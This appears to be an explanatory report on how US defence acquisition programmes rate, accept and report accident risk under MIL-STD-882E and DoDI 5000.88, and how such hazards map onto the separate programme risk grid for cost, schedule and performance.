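# Safety and accident risk in the risk management of defence acquisition programmes

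## What counts as a risk in a defence programme

Defence acquisition covers deciding what equipment armed forces need, paying companies to design and build it, testing it, bringing it into service and maintaining it until disposal. Most of this work happens inside programmes, each with its own budget, staff and timetable. The people who run programmes use the word "risk" for two different things. One is that the programme may deliver late, overspend or produce something that does less than the forces asked for. The other is that the equipment may accidentally kill or injure people, often its own crew. The two are easily confused because officials record both as a likelihood and a consequence, plot both on coloured grids and make one manager responsible for both.

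### The programme and its baseline

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), the military's standard practice for preventing accidents, defines an acquisition programme as a directed, funded effort to provide equipment, a weapon, an information system or a service in response to an approved need. Both a new fighter and a radar upgrade for an old one count.

A large programme takes years and goes through phases in which engineers compare possible solutions, mature the technology, develop the product, build it, and then support it in the field. At set points, a senior official called the milestone decision authority reviews the programme. The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) requires that official to judge whether the programme is ready for its next phase and whether to commit the money.

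Risk is measured against the baseline, the programme's approved set of targets. For major programmes, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the secretary of a military department to prepare a baseline before development begins, again before production, and again before full-rate production. The baseline must describe the programme's estimated cost, schedule, performance and supportability (how readily the forces can keep the equipment working), plus "any other factor". Once development has started, the department may not commit money to a programme without an approved baseline unless the under secretary for acquisition specifically allows it. Programme managers must report deviations from the baseline.

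Cost growth can end a defence programme. Under the U.S. Code, growth in unit cost becomes critical at 25 percent over the current baseline or 50 percent over the original baseline, whichever comes first. If the current baseline puts the price of one aircraft at $80 million, the first threshold is $100 million. Once growth is critical, the department must reassess the programme, with a legal presumption that it will be terminated.

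The programme manager has the authority and responsibility to deliver the system. Even the Department of Defense's standard for preventing accidents defines the manager's accountability in terms of the baseline, as credible reporting of cost, schedule and performance. The department's acquisition policy also lists speed of delivery as its first priority.

Managers have safety duties. *System Safety Approach to Acquisition Risk and Cost Management*, a web page by Navy safety staff for programme offices, told them to require a safe system from the contractor and to make safety a priority in design. But a manager who leaves a fuel line too close to a hot engine casing may have nothing to report against the baseline for years, whereas a six-month delay is a deviation to report. The law does not list accidents among the baseline's contents, though they could fall under "any other factor", and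 a programme can write a safety feature into its performance requirements.

### Programme risk and accident risk

Programme risk is the chance that an event will make a programme miss its cost, schedule or performance targets. This is close to the definition in the Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) ("the programme risk guide"). Programme offices sort these risks by origin into technical, programmatic and business risks. A technical risk may stop the product performing as intended, but it can also raise costs or delay the programme. If the harmful event has already happened or is certain to happen, the department calls it an issue rather than a risk.

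Accident risk starts from a hazard, which is a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. The US military calls the accident a mishap, a term that covers unplanned death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, and harm to the environment. Accident risk, also called safety risk, is the severity of a possible mishap combined with its probability. A causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard. With the badly placed fuel line, the line's position is the hazard, the vibration that cracks it is the causal factor, and the fire is the mishap.

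System safety is the engineering discipline of finding hazards, removing or reducing them, and recording the risk that remains. It developed in response to the failures of American rockets in the late 1950s and early 1960s. US acquisition policy includes accident risk in a wider category called environment, safety and occupational health (ESOH).

Risks to a programme's schedule, cost and performance differ from risks to safety, though the same part can cause both. For example, a new aircraft's engine might come from a single supplier. If the supplier has trouble casting turbine blades and delivers eight months late, the programme has a schedule problem, and probably a cost problem too, because it must keep paying people while they wait. If the engine arrives on time but gives five percent less thrust than the contract required, the aircraft has a performance problem and carries less or flies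 less far. Neither problem hurts anyone, as long as the pilots know about the lower thrust and load the aircraft accordingly. If the engine catches fire in flight, people may die, whether or not the aircraft was delivered on schedule.

A programme office can measure a delay in months or a thrust shortfall in pounds against the programme's baseline, but it cannot measure a death that way. A fire that kills a mechanic in an aircraft's fifteenth year of service may breach no target, because the programme met its targets long before. In *Environment, Safety, and Occupational Health (ESOH) Risk Management*, a set of slides by the Pentagon's lead official for ESOH in acquisition, Asiello (2017) notes that programme offices put less emphasis on programme risk once equipment is in service, but have to identify and track accident risks for as long as the system exists. Programme risk and accident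 risk therefore have separate scales for likelihood and harm.

### How each kind of risk causes the other

The risks are linked even though they are rated on separate scales, because one hazard can make the engine miss its schedule, cost and performance targets. Suppose the engine fire happens during flight testing. The military grounds the test aircraft and engineers spend months moving the fuel line, so the engine is late and over budget. If some aircraft have to fly in the meantime, pilots may be ordered to limit the throttle to keep the casing cool, and the engine then produces too little thrust as well.

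In Asiello's less dramatic and perhaps more typical example, an aircraft exceeded the noise limits around its planned bases and training areas. The programme had to stop using the aircraft as intended and could not field it as planned.

Schedule pressure can also lead to an accident. If the engine is eight months late, a manager trying to recover the original delivery date may be tempted to shorten the long endurance run, in which engineers hold an engine at high power to see what cracks, or to start building production engines before testing ends. This overlap is called concurrency, and the U.S. Code requires the strategy for a major programme to identify its main sources of risk, partly so that managers can limit concurrency. Either shortcut can leave the cracked fuel line undiscovered until the engines are in aircraft with crews aboard. Asiello describes a milder case in which a test site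 was about to become unavailable. Testing earlier avoided a delay but left too little time for the environmental analysis and paperwork that the testing required.

These links give even a manager who cares only about the baseline some reason to look for hazards. Navy safety staff argued in *System Safety Approach to Acquisition Risk and Cost Management* that hazards not found until late in design lead to poor performance, expensive retrofits, higher budgets and missed schedules, as well as greater danger to personnel. The argument is strongest early in the programme, when moving a fuel line means changing a drawing. Near the delivery date, the same fix costs far more and could delay delivery, so a manager who cares only about the baseline may prefer to leave the line where it is and risk its failure.

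### Who has authority over a programme

In the US, the chain of authority for deciding when a risk is worth taking starts with the programme manager. Next comes the programme executive officer, who typically oversees a group of related programmes, and then the component acquisition executive, the senior acquisition official of a military department or defence agency. In the Navy, that is the assistant secretary for research, development and acquisition, who accepts "high" mishap risk under *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007). The defense acquisition executive ranks above the separate departments. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment holds this role, sets acquisition policy and supervises the whole system.

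Boards and staff offices advise these officials but do not replace them, as the Department of Defense states explicitly in its acquisition instruction. U.S. Air Force policy likewise gives every programme a clear acquisition chain of command and delegates authority to the lowest appropriate level.

Accepting an accident risk means that a named official records a decision to expose people or equipment to a known risk. Under *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the US Department of Defense's instruction on engineering, the risk must be accepted before the exposure, and more serious risks need acceptance by more senior officials. For the more serious risks, a user representative, who speaks for the people exposed, must also agree. Asiello observed that nobody formally accepts a programme risk, and that acceptance is implicit once the manager has briefed the risk at a review.

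Referring an accident risk to a more senior official moves the decision somewhat further from the programme's daily pressures but keeps it within acquisition. The executive who accepts a high risk also has programmes to deliver, and of the people who must agree, only the user representative comes from the side that will use the equipment.

### Risk in the system and risk in the operation

Armed forces also take operational risks, which engineers cannot remove. A commander who sends an aircraft past enemy air defences weighs the danger from the enemy and the mission against the mission's value, and the decision covers only that mission. A badly placed fuel line, by contrast, is a risk built into the aircraft. It is present on training flights and in the hangar, and a commander can do little about it except restrict or stop flying. An aircraft shot down by an enemy missile has not suffered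 a mishap, because the enemy intended the loss. Asiello accordingly describes environment, safety and occupational health (ESOH) work in acquisition as support for the military's mission during non-combat activities.

A programme short of time can reduce its schedule risk but increase the risk of an accident by leaving a hazardous fuel line where it is and relying on crews to follow a warning in the flight manual. The Department of Defense wrote its safety standard partly to discourage this. The standard's foreword sets the aim of dealing with hazards during engineering "rather than addressing hazards as operational considerations", and the standard ranks design changes above warnings, procedures and training.

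The boundary between built-in and operational risk blurs in war. A commander may decide to fly aircraft with the bad fuel line because the mission is urgent enough, which makes the built-in risk part of an operational one. That decision can be sensible, but only if the commander knows about the fuel line. Combat does not excuse the designer either. A weapon that injures its own side through a fault has still caused unintended harm, and the definition of a mishap contains no exception for combat.

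### Three ways to organise the two kinds of risk

Accident risk and programme risk measure different things but cause each other, so a defence organisation has to choose how closely to integrate their management.

A programme can treat accident risk as one more programme risk. The risk of an engine fire then goes into the same register as the risk of late turbine blades, is scored on the same scale, and competes for the same money. The reason for doing this is that both risks draw on one budget and a limited number of engineers, who cannot work on thrust while they are moving a fuel line. A single ranked list lets the person who funds the fixes compare all the risks together. Under DoDI 5000.88, US managers already handle a related category, risks tied to environmental and safety statutes, through the ordinary programme risk process.

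Under current US guidance, programmes assess accident risk separately from other risks but report them together. Engineers rate hazards on a separate scale, the appropriate official accepts the remaining risk, and the Department of Defense requires programme reviews to cover every serious and high accident risk. The separate scale means nobody has to express a death as months of delay, and the official's signature shows who decided to expose people to the risk. The risks are reported together because a reviewer cannot judge a schedule properly without knowing about a fire hazard, for example. Trade-offs between safety and other goals remain possible, since the department defines system safety as achieving acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost".

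Under a stricter arrangement, the programme cannot trade away certain safety requirements. Someone who is not responsible for the programme's cost or schedule sets the requirement or certifies that the system meets it. The manager may have some freedom in how to comply, but cannot relax the requirement to recover time. US submarines and nuclear weapons have requirements of this sort. More ordinary programmes are subject to a milder form of this control through the external safety reviews, approvals and certifications that DoDI 5000.88 requires them to list. The argument for the stricter arrangement is that a manager choosing between fire protection and a delivery date is held to the date by the programme baseline, and some accidents are bad enough that nobody with that incentive should make the choice.

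## The US system safety standard and who accepts the risk of an accident

US defence programmes rate accident risks with the tables in MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard. Another document, DoDI 5000.88, links each rating to the official who may accept the risk. The rating engineers give to a badly placed fuel line, for example, determines whether the programme manager can accept the risk or must refer it to a more senior official.

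### From missile rules to revision E

The US Air Force wrote the first system safety rules in the early 1960s for its ballistic missiles, and in 1969 the Department of Defense extended them to all the services in the first MIL-STD-882. Later revisions differed mainly in how closely they directed contractors. Revision C (1993) prescribed the work. Revision D, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), replaced it during a wider reform of acquisition. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing on the next revision, Walker (2012) summed up revision D as specifying what contractors had to achieve and leaving them to decide how. From 2004 the department required programmes to use revision D in all development work and in engineering on equipment already in service.

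The Department of Defense issued revision E of the standard in May 2012 and brought back detailed task descriptions, which both government and industry had asked for. The tasks are optional, and each applies only if the contract names it. If a contract cites the standard but names no tasks, the contractor has to follow only the definitions and general requirements. The department advises programmes to estimate the time and effort each task will take so that they can choose tasks that fit the schedule and the funding.

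Change 1, of September 2023, mostly concerns civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traced it to a departmental plan for reducing civilian harm. Under the plan, safety reviews of future weapons should consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust its explosive yield. This extends the standard somewhat beyond accidents, because a weapon that works as designed can also harm civilians.

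Revision F has not appeared. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a commercial catalogue entry, lists Change 1 as the current version. The department has considered dropping the standard, since federal agencies are supposed to use non-government standards where practical. According to Hales, a working group identified 31 candidates but found only one worth a full evaluation, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The group rejected it in December 2022 because, among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), an industry conference presentation, reports that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in revision E by October 2024. The Air Force, which maintains the standard, was to write revision F only if the group recommended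 it and a departmental council approved.

### The eight steps

The Department of Defense divides system safety into eight steps, which engineers may need to repeat. For the fuel line near the hot engine casing, they would go roughly like this:

1. The programme manager and the contractor write down their approach, including which safety requirements apply and how officials will accept risks. They set up a hazard tracking system, a database that follows each hazard from discovery to acceptance.
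2. Engineers search for hazards in the hardware, the software and the way people will use the aircraft, and in the accident records of similar aircraft. Someone notices the fuel line.
3. They rate the severity and probability of a fire. This first rating, the initial risk, stays on record for comparison.
4. They list possible fixes and estimate how far each would reduce the risk. The level the manager plans to reach is the target risk.
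5. They choose fixes, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and carry them out. They also present the hazard and their progress at technical reviews.
6. They check by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that the fix is in place and works.
7. The appropriate official accepts the remaining risk before anyone flies the aircraft.
8. The programme office keeps looking for hazards for as long as the aircraft is in service. If accident reports show that fires are likelier than the engineers thought, an official has to accept the revised risk.

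Both the contractor and the government have access to the tracking system, and the government keeps rights to the data.

### Rating severity and probability

In the third step, engineers assign each hazard one of four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any of the results in that category's row.

| Severity | People | Environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
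| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible harm | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible harm | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible harm | $100,000 to under $1 million |
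| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal harm | Under $100,000 |

If a pilot ejects safely from an $80 million fighter and the aircraft is lost, the accident is still catastrophic because of the financial loss. Catastrophic is the top severity category and has no subdivisions, so a hazard that could kill one mechanic has the same severity as one that could kill a hundred passengers.

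Engineers then choose a probability level. The Department of Defense prefers numerical probabilities when good data exist and otherwise accepts verbal descriptions. The figures below come from Appendix A of the standard, which is optional guidance.

| Probability | For a single item | Across the fleet | Example figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | Continuously experienced | 1 in 10 or more |
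| B. Probable | Will occur several times in its life | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| C. Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D. Remote | Unlikely but possible in its life | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected | 1 in 1 million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E. Improbable | So unlikely that it may never be experienced | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in 1 million |
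| F. Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

A probability needs a denominator, and the appendix offers several, including flight hours, missile firings, years of service and the life of one item. The choice can greatly change the same hazard's rating. Suppose engineers expect a fuel line fire to destroy one aircraft every two million flight hours. Per flight hour, the probability is less than one in a million, so the fire is rated improbable. But if each aircraft flies 8,000 hours in its life, the chance of losing any given aircraft is 0.4 percent, and the fire is rated occasional. With 500 aircraft, the air force should expect to lose two.

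The verbal descriptions do not establish which denominator to use, because they fit the figures badly. Few people would call a 0.4 percent chance "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item", though the fleet description of several occurrences is a closer fit. Programmes must at least document the numerical definitions they use, so a reviewer can see which denominator they chose.

The risk matrix combines the two ratings:

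| Severity | A. Frequent | B. Probable | C. Occasional | D. Remote | E. Improbable | F. Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Catastrophic** | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| **2. Critical** | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| **3. Marginal** | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| **4. Negligible** | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

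The fuel line is a medium risk (code 1E) when measured per flight hour and a high risk (1C) when measured over the life of an aircraft. A hazard that could kill someone is never rated low, however improbable, because the low rating is only for harm too slight to cause a lost working day. But the matrix does not prohibit any risk, and a programme may go ahead with a high one if the right officials agree.

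Software has its own tables, because engineers cannot estimate its failure rate from past use as they can for hardware.

Military departments can approve changes to the tables. In 2014, the Air Force let programmes add figures to the probability levels but not change the severity categories, according to *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance*, a briefing by Forbes (2014), an official in the service's acquisition office. Forbes argued that nobody could credibly ask the service's top acquisition official to accept a "high" risk that involved no death, no loss above $10 million and no irreversible environmental damage.

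Local rules can be looser. Under U.S. Air Force rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, the centre's commander approves high risks without first consulting anyone outside the centre, then informs two higher safety offices within five working days. The centre also relabels the standard's serious risks as medium and lets the head of the responsible group or division approve them.

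### Redesign first, training last

For the fourth step, the Department of Defense ranks the kinds of fix from most to least effective. The best is to choose a design or material that removes the hazard, for example by routing the fuel line so that leaking fuel cannot reach anything hot. If that is not feasible, engineers should change the design to make a fire less likely or less severe, perhaps with a stronger line. Next come engineered features that interrupt an accident once it has started, such as a valve that shuts off the fuel automatically, and then warning devices, such as a fire light in the cockpit. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last.

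The order reflects how much each fix depends on people. A rerouted fuel line protects even a tired pilot, while a warning in the flight manual protects only a pilot who remembers it at the right moment. The department therefore tells programmes to avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. It also does not let them rate a hazard as eliminated because of training or warnings.

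But the wording leaves room for judgement. Programmes "should" avoid relying on training alone, and they may move down the list whenever a better fix is not feasible. The people who judge feasibility also weigh cost. Once the factory has built forty aircraft, a manager can easily argue that rerouting the fuel line is no longer feasible, and the programme may settle for a throttle limit and a page in the manual.

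### Who has to agree

Section 3.6.e of DoDI 5000.88 names the officials who accept risks in the seventh step. The component acquisition executive accepts high risks, or the defense acquisition executive may do so. An official at programme executive officer level accepts serious risks, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. The lead systems engineer, the programme's senior engineer, is responsible for documenting the acceptance before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

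The user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. When a system enters service, the representative is the command that formally represented its users during acquisition. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the official accepting the risk, so a junior officer cannot give the agreement when an assistant secretary is accepting the risk. Forbes explained that the department created this role because operators and maintainers, not acquisition officials, would be exposed to the risk.

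According to Forbes, if either the acquisition official or the user representative finds the risk unacceptable, the test or fielding should wait until engineers have lowered it. Acceptance should have a time limit, such as the length of a test or the time needed to install a fix. It can last for the rest of the system's life only if no further fixes are planned. On a joint programme, the lead service has the authority to accept the risk, but Forbes advised that every participating service should supply a user representative.

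These rules were still in force in 2026. *DoW Instructions*, the official list kept by the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), has entries as late as 31 August 2026 but still lists DoDI 5000.88 with its original date of 18 November 2020 and no recorded change. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has no newer version either.

But the offices and procedures that the rules rely on have changed. The safety standard identifies the user representative for fielding through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process by which the military decided what equipment it needed. The department replaced that process in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University. The department also began replacing programme executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives in 2025, and in the Army these executives now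 decide when equipment is ready to issue to units, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (2026).

### The 2007 change

Until 2007, officials accepted only what the department called residual risk, the risk left after engineers had installed and checked every planned fix. Waiting until then let officials know the final state of a design before signing for it. But engineers usually finish the last fixes around the time a system enters service, so officials signed just before or just after fielding. By then, test pilots, and sometimes troops, had been using the system for months or years without some of the fixes.

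Forbes gives two examples of the fatal accidents that led to the change. In both, the appropriate senior officials had not yet reviewed the risk. In one, an aircraft was in developmental testing without all the safety measures planned for the test. In the other, troops were using tactical vehicles in combat while the programme was still modifying them to reduce a high risk of rolling over.

Seeking acceptance late also left senior officials with few options besides accepting the risk. By the time it reached them, the programme had spent the money and built the equipment, and the forces were waiting for it.

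On 7 March 2007 the under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics ended the practice in a policy memorandum. Since then, an official has had to accept a risk before a programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it, including in tests. The safety standard calls this event risk, meaning the risk of a particular configuration of hardware and software during a particular event. An official may therefore have to accept the risk from one hazard several times. The fuel line might be a high risk on the first test flights, with no shut-off valve and a temporary throttle limit, a serious risk in operational tests after engineers add the valve, and a medium risk in service after they reroute the line. Each decision is about the aircraft as it is at that stage, so a promise to reroute the line later does not lower the rating for the first flight.

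The change puts the decision in front of a named official while refusing is still fairly cheap.

### When the equipment is already in service

The 2007 rule is harder to apply when engineers discover a high risk in an aircraft that squadrons already fly, because crews are already exposed to it. Read literally, the rule would require the service to ground the whole fleet until the component acquisition executive had signed to accept the risk, even if the paperwork took only a few days.

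The Air Force dealt with this through interim acceptance, Forbes wrote in 2014. The programme manager had to notify the component acquisition executive and the user representative within 24 hours of recognising the risk. Unless one of them objected, the notification established an interim acceptance, typically for several days. The manager used the time to warn the units flying the aircraft, describe the risk in more detail and look for quick changes in procedure.

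Before the interim period ended, the manager had to ask both officials to formally accept the risk for a longer but fixed period, during which the programme could look for a physical fix, find the money and set a schedule. If they refused, the Air Force had to ground the aircraft until engineers lowered the risk. If they agreed and the fix was late, the manager could ask for an extension.

For those first few days, flying continues unless a senior official objects, which reverses the usual rule. The programme manager, who normally cannot accept a high risk, chooses how long the period lasts. This is defensible for a few days, since grounding a fleet has its own drawbacks and the senior officials at least know about the hazard. The extensions are more worrying because Forbes mentions no limit on their number, so a fleet could fly for years on a series of properly signed temporary acceptances.

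### Cost limits and the engineer's employer

Under the safety standard, a programme that cannot eliminate a hazard should reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". The Department of Defense judges programme managers against the same three targets. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further fixes. The standard therefore provides no outside test of how safe a system must be, and the decision depends largely on who the officials are and what they are told.

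The people who accept the risk of an accident get their information from inside the programme. In DoDI 5000.88, the Department of Defense makes the lead systems engineer, "working for the PM" (the programme manager), responsible for analysing hazards and assessing their risks.

There is a good case for this arrangement. Design work has to end at some point, and a rule that ignored cost would let engineers keep improving the fuel system indefinitely while crews flew an older and perhaps more dangerous aircraft. Safety engineers inside the programme also see the drawings early, whereas an outside inspector might not see the fuel line until the engine was finished. The manager cannot accept high or serious risks, which need a more senior signature and the users' agreement, and the hazard tracking system preserves the record. Some equipment also gets specialist review under separate Department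 of War instructions on airworthiness and on safety reviews for weapons and lasers.

The objection is that nobody in this chain has to be independent of the programme's goals. The senior acquisition officials also have programmes to deliver. Even the user representative speaks for a command that may have waited years for the aircraft and may prefer a risky one now to a safer one later.

Requiring more senior officials to accept larger risks protects people only if the engineers have rated the hazard correctly. If they rate the likelihood of a catastrophic hazard as remote, it is a serious risk and goes to the programme executive officer and the user representative. If they rate it as improbable, it is a medium risk, and the programme manager can accept it without either of them. On the example scale, the boundary between remote and improbable is one in a million.

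Testing can rarely show which side of that boundary a hazard is on. If the test aircraft fly 3,000 hours without a fire, that rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a fire rate above about one per 1,000 hours. The claim that fires are a thousand times rarer than that has to rest on analysis and engineering judgement, and the engineers making the judgement work for the person who would benefit from a medium rating. Even an honest engineer with two defensible estimates is under some pressure to choose the one that would not delay the first flight by a month.

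The department requires the user representative to take part throughout the system's life, so the representative could challenge a rating. But the representative's formal agreement is needed only after the engineers have rated the risk as serious or high.

Elsewhere in DoDI 5000.88, the Department of Defense calls periodic review by independent technical staff a "core best practice". The component acquisition executive approves the members of each review team to keep out the programme office's influence, and the team reports directly to that executive. Its task is to find problems that endanger the programme's or the mission's objectives. A team might well report the fuel line as such a problem, but the section on system safety does not require an independent team to check the hazard ratings.

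## The US programme risk guide and how it reports safety hazards

The Department of Defense reissued its programme risk guide in September 2023. The guide gives programme offices a coloured grid for showing risks to the officials who review them. Its scales for likelihood and harm differ from those in the safety standard, so an office that wants to show a fire hazard on the same grid as a late delivery has to convert the hazard's rating, and the usual conversions lose information.

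### How programme offices rate a risk

The department suggests writing each programme risk as an if–then statement, such as "if the supplier cannot cast turbine blades reliably, then the engines will arrive eight months late". The guide is not binding, and programmes may adjust its scales.

Analysts rate the consequence from 1 to 5 three times, for cost, schedule and performance. They assume that the event has happened in full and that nobody has reduced its effects. The department's sample criteria for major programmes are roughly these:

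| Consequence | Cost | Schedule | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Critical | At least 10% over the baseline target, or above the affordability cap | Misses a baseline deadline | Fails a key requirement or cannot meet mission objectives |
| 4. Significant | 5% to under 10% over | Slips to within two months of a baseline deadline, or reaches units over six months late | Crews need work-arounds to meet mission objectives |
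| 3. Moderate | 1% to under 5% over | Meets baseline target dates, but other important events may slip | Misses lesser technical targets |
| 2. Minor | Under 1% over | Slips a little but meets all key dates | Loses a little performance, with little effect on objectives |
| 1. Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The worst of the three ratings becomes the risk's overall consequence rating. An event that scores 2 for cost, 3 for schedule and 2 for performance has a consequence rating of 3.

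The department measures consequence "as a deviation against program cost, schedule, and performance baselines", with no column for deaths. An accident that kills a crew therefore affects the rating only through the money, time or capability the programme loses.

The grid combines the consequence with one of five likelihood levels:

| Likelihood | 1. Minimal | 2. Minor | 3. Moderate | 4. Significant | 5. Critical |
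|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5. Near certainty** (over 80% to 99%) | Low | Moderate | High | High | High |
| **4. Highly likely** (over 60% to 80%) | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| **3. Likely** (over 40% to 60%) | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| **2. Low likelihood** (over 20% to 40%) | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| **1. Not likely** (over 1% to 20%) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

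The guide's probability scale starts above 1 percent, while most of the safety standard's scale lies below that. The guide's starting point makes sense for delays and overspending, because few managers would spend much time on a 1-in-500 chance of a late delivery when they face a dozen problems that each have a 50 percent chance of happening.

As under the safety standard, the rating shows the current risk, assuming the planned fix fails or never happens.

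The colour is only one factor in deciding which risks to tackle first. The department also suggests multiplying a risk's likelihood by its cost, then subtracting the cost of the fix. In one of its examples, a 70 percent chance of losing $10 million has an expected cost of $7 million, so a $1 million fix should return a net $6 million. The department cautions that this method may suit cost and schedule risks better than performance risks. A threat to a critical requirement should normally come first, even if fixing it has a lower return.

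### Which hazards reach the programme grid

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Guide for DOD Acquisition* (2006) excluded environment, safety and occupational health (ESOH) hazards in a note in its preface and referred readers to the safety standard. The department's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2017) also left the detail to the standard, but it told programmes to develop a way of mapping hazards into their overall risk process.

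The 2023 guide is a little less direct. According to its scope clause, it "does not attempt to address, in detail, specific requirements" for system safety, and the clause's instruction about mapping now covers only cybersecurity. In its later advice on reporting, the Department of Defense says programmes should consider hazards as part of overall risk management because they usually affect cost, schedule and performance. It recommends, as a best practice, that programmes put current high hazards on the same grid as other risks at key decision points. The department leaves each military service to devise its own way of translating hazards onto that grid.

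The guide's best practice covers less than DoDI 5000.88, which requires programme reviews to cover serious accident risks as well as high ones. A manager who followed only the guide could leave every serious hazard off the grid, and would then have to report those hazards to the review another way.

Under DoDI 5000.88, the risk of not complying with environmental and safety law goes through the ordinary programme process, but it can have the same source as an accident risk. Suppose a factory uses a solvent that regulators may soon ban. The possible ban is a programme risk because finding a substitute could delay production. If the solvent could also poison the mechanics who use it, the poisoning is an accident risk, which engineers rate under the safety standard.

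### One hazard on both scales

Suppose engineers find a hazard in a new type of aircraft and estimate a 1-in-2,000 chance that it will destroy a given aircraft and kill the crew during that aircraft's life. Each aircraft costs $100 million, and the air force plans to buy 400.

Under the safety standard, the hazard is a serious risk because its severity is catastrophic and its probability is remote. The programme manager has no authority to accept a risk at that level.

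If the analyst considers one aircraft, the hazard is too unlikely to register on the programme scale. Its probability is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 percent, and the scale's lowest level begins at 1 percent.

The hazard does register when it is assessed across the fleet. The chance that none of the 400 aircraft is lost is 0.9995 to the power of 400, or about 82 percent. The chance of losing at least one is therefore about 18 percent, near the top of likelihood level 1. That chance passes 1 percent once the fleet has 21 aircraft, assuming each flies for a full life.

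The consequence rating depends on when the accident happens. Replacing one aircraft would add $100 million to a $40 billion purchase, or 0.25 percent. On cost alone, that is a minor consequence, and the overall risk is low. Even that rating may overstate the effect, because most crashes would happen after the programme had delivered the aircraft and met its targets. A crash during flight testing could ground the test aircraft long enough for the programme to miss a baseline deadline, which is a critical consequence. The risk would then be moderate, the highest rating available at likelihood level 1 regardless of how many people the accident killed.

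The expected loss is $50,000 per aircraft, or $20 million for the fleet. If a redesign would remove the hazard for $2 million in total, it would cost 40 times the expected loss on one aircraft but only a tenth of the expected loss for the fleet.

The fleet comparison is the right one, because the $2 million redesign protects all 400 aircraft at a cost of $5,000 each. But the manager who has to pay for it may have only six aircraft, all in testing. The expected loss on those six is $300,000 even over their full lives, and most of the benefit would go to squadrons that do not exist yet.

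These figures leave out the crew. For a $100 million aircraft, this makes little difference to the decision, because the value of the aircraft alone justifies the redesign. It would matter much more for a $400,000 truck carrying nine soldiers. With the same probability and number of vehicles, the expected loss of trucks is $80,000, so a $2 million redesign looks wasteful. But without the redesign, the army should expect about two deaths if each accident killed everyone aboard.

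### Translating one rating into the other

A programme office can avoid these calculations by translating the ratings themselves. Asiello, the Pentagon's ESOH lead, showed an example in 2017 that assigns each combination of severity and probability in the safety standard to a cell on the programme grid. For catastrophic hazards, it works like this:

| Catastrophic hazard | Example probability in the safety standard | Programme likelihood level | What that level means |
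|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Frequent | 10% or more | 5 | Over 80% to 99% |
| 1B. Probable | 1% to under 10% | 4 | Over 60% to 80% |
| 1C. Occasional | 0.1% to under 1% | 3 | Over 40% to 60% |
| 1D. Remote | 0.0001% to under 0.1% | 2 | Over 20% to 40% |
| 1E. Improbable | Under 0.0001% | 1 | Over 1% to 20% |

The translation keeps catastrophic hazards in order of likelihood and keeps the rarer ones on the grid, but it discards their probabilities. It puts the invented hazard, which has a probability of 0.05 percent, at a level that means 20 to 40 percent, at least 400 times too high. A reviewer who took that level literally and assumed a 30 percent chance would calculate an expected loss of $30 million per aircraft instead of $50,000.

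The colours also fail to show a difference in who can accept the risk. Catastrophic hazards appear to go in the column for critical consequences, where the programme risk guide rates likelihood levels 1 and 2 as moderate. A remote catastrophic hazard would then have the same colour as an improbable one, although the programme manager can accept only the improbable one on their own authority.

The Air Force has its own translation, which Forbes told programme offices in 2014 they had to use. The Department of the Air Force's *Integrated Life Cycle Management* (2021), a pamphlet of recommended procedures, also contains a translation.

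The services use the same words differently, so agreeing on labels is not enough. Fellows and Nix pointed out in *Speaking a Common Risk Management Language with Executives and Program Managers* that an Army pamphlet on accident risk has "extremely high" as its top rating and "high" as its second. An Army "high" therefore corresponds to "serious" under the safety standard. The pamphlet also counts a loss of $2 million as catastrophic, while the standard's threshold is $10 million.

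Fellows and Nix, who worked for the engineering firm A-P-T Research, concluded that programmes cannot map hazards directly onto the programme grid without changing its scales. If analysts use the real probabilities, almost every hazard falls in the bottom right-hand corner and rates moderate at most. A 10 percent chance of one death gets the same rating as a 10 percent chance of 20 deaths. The safety standard also treats these two risks alike, but it rates both as high.

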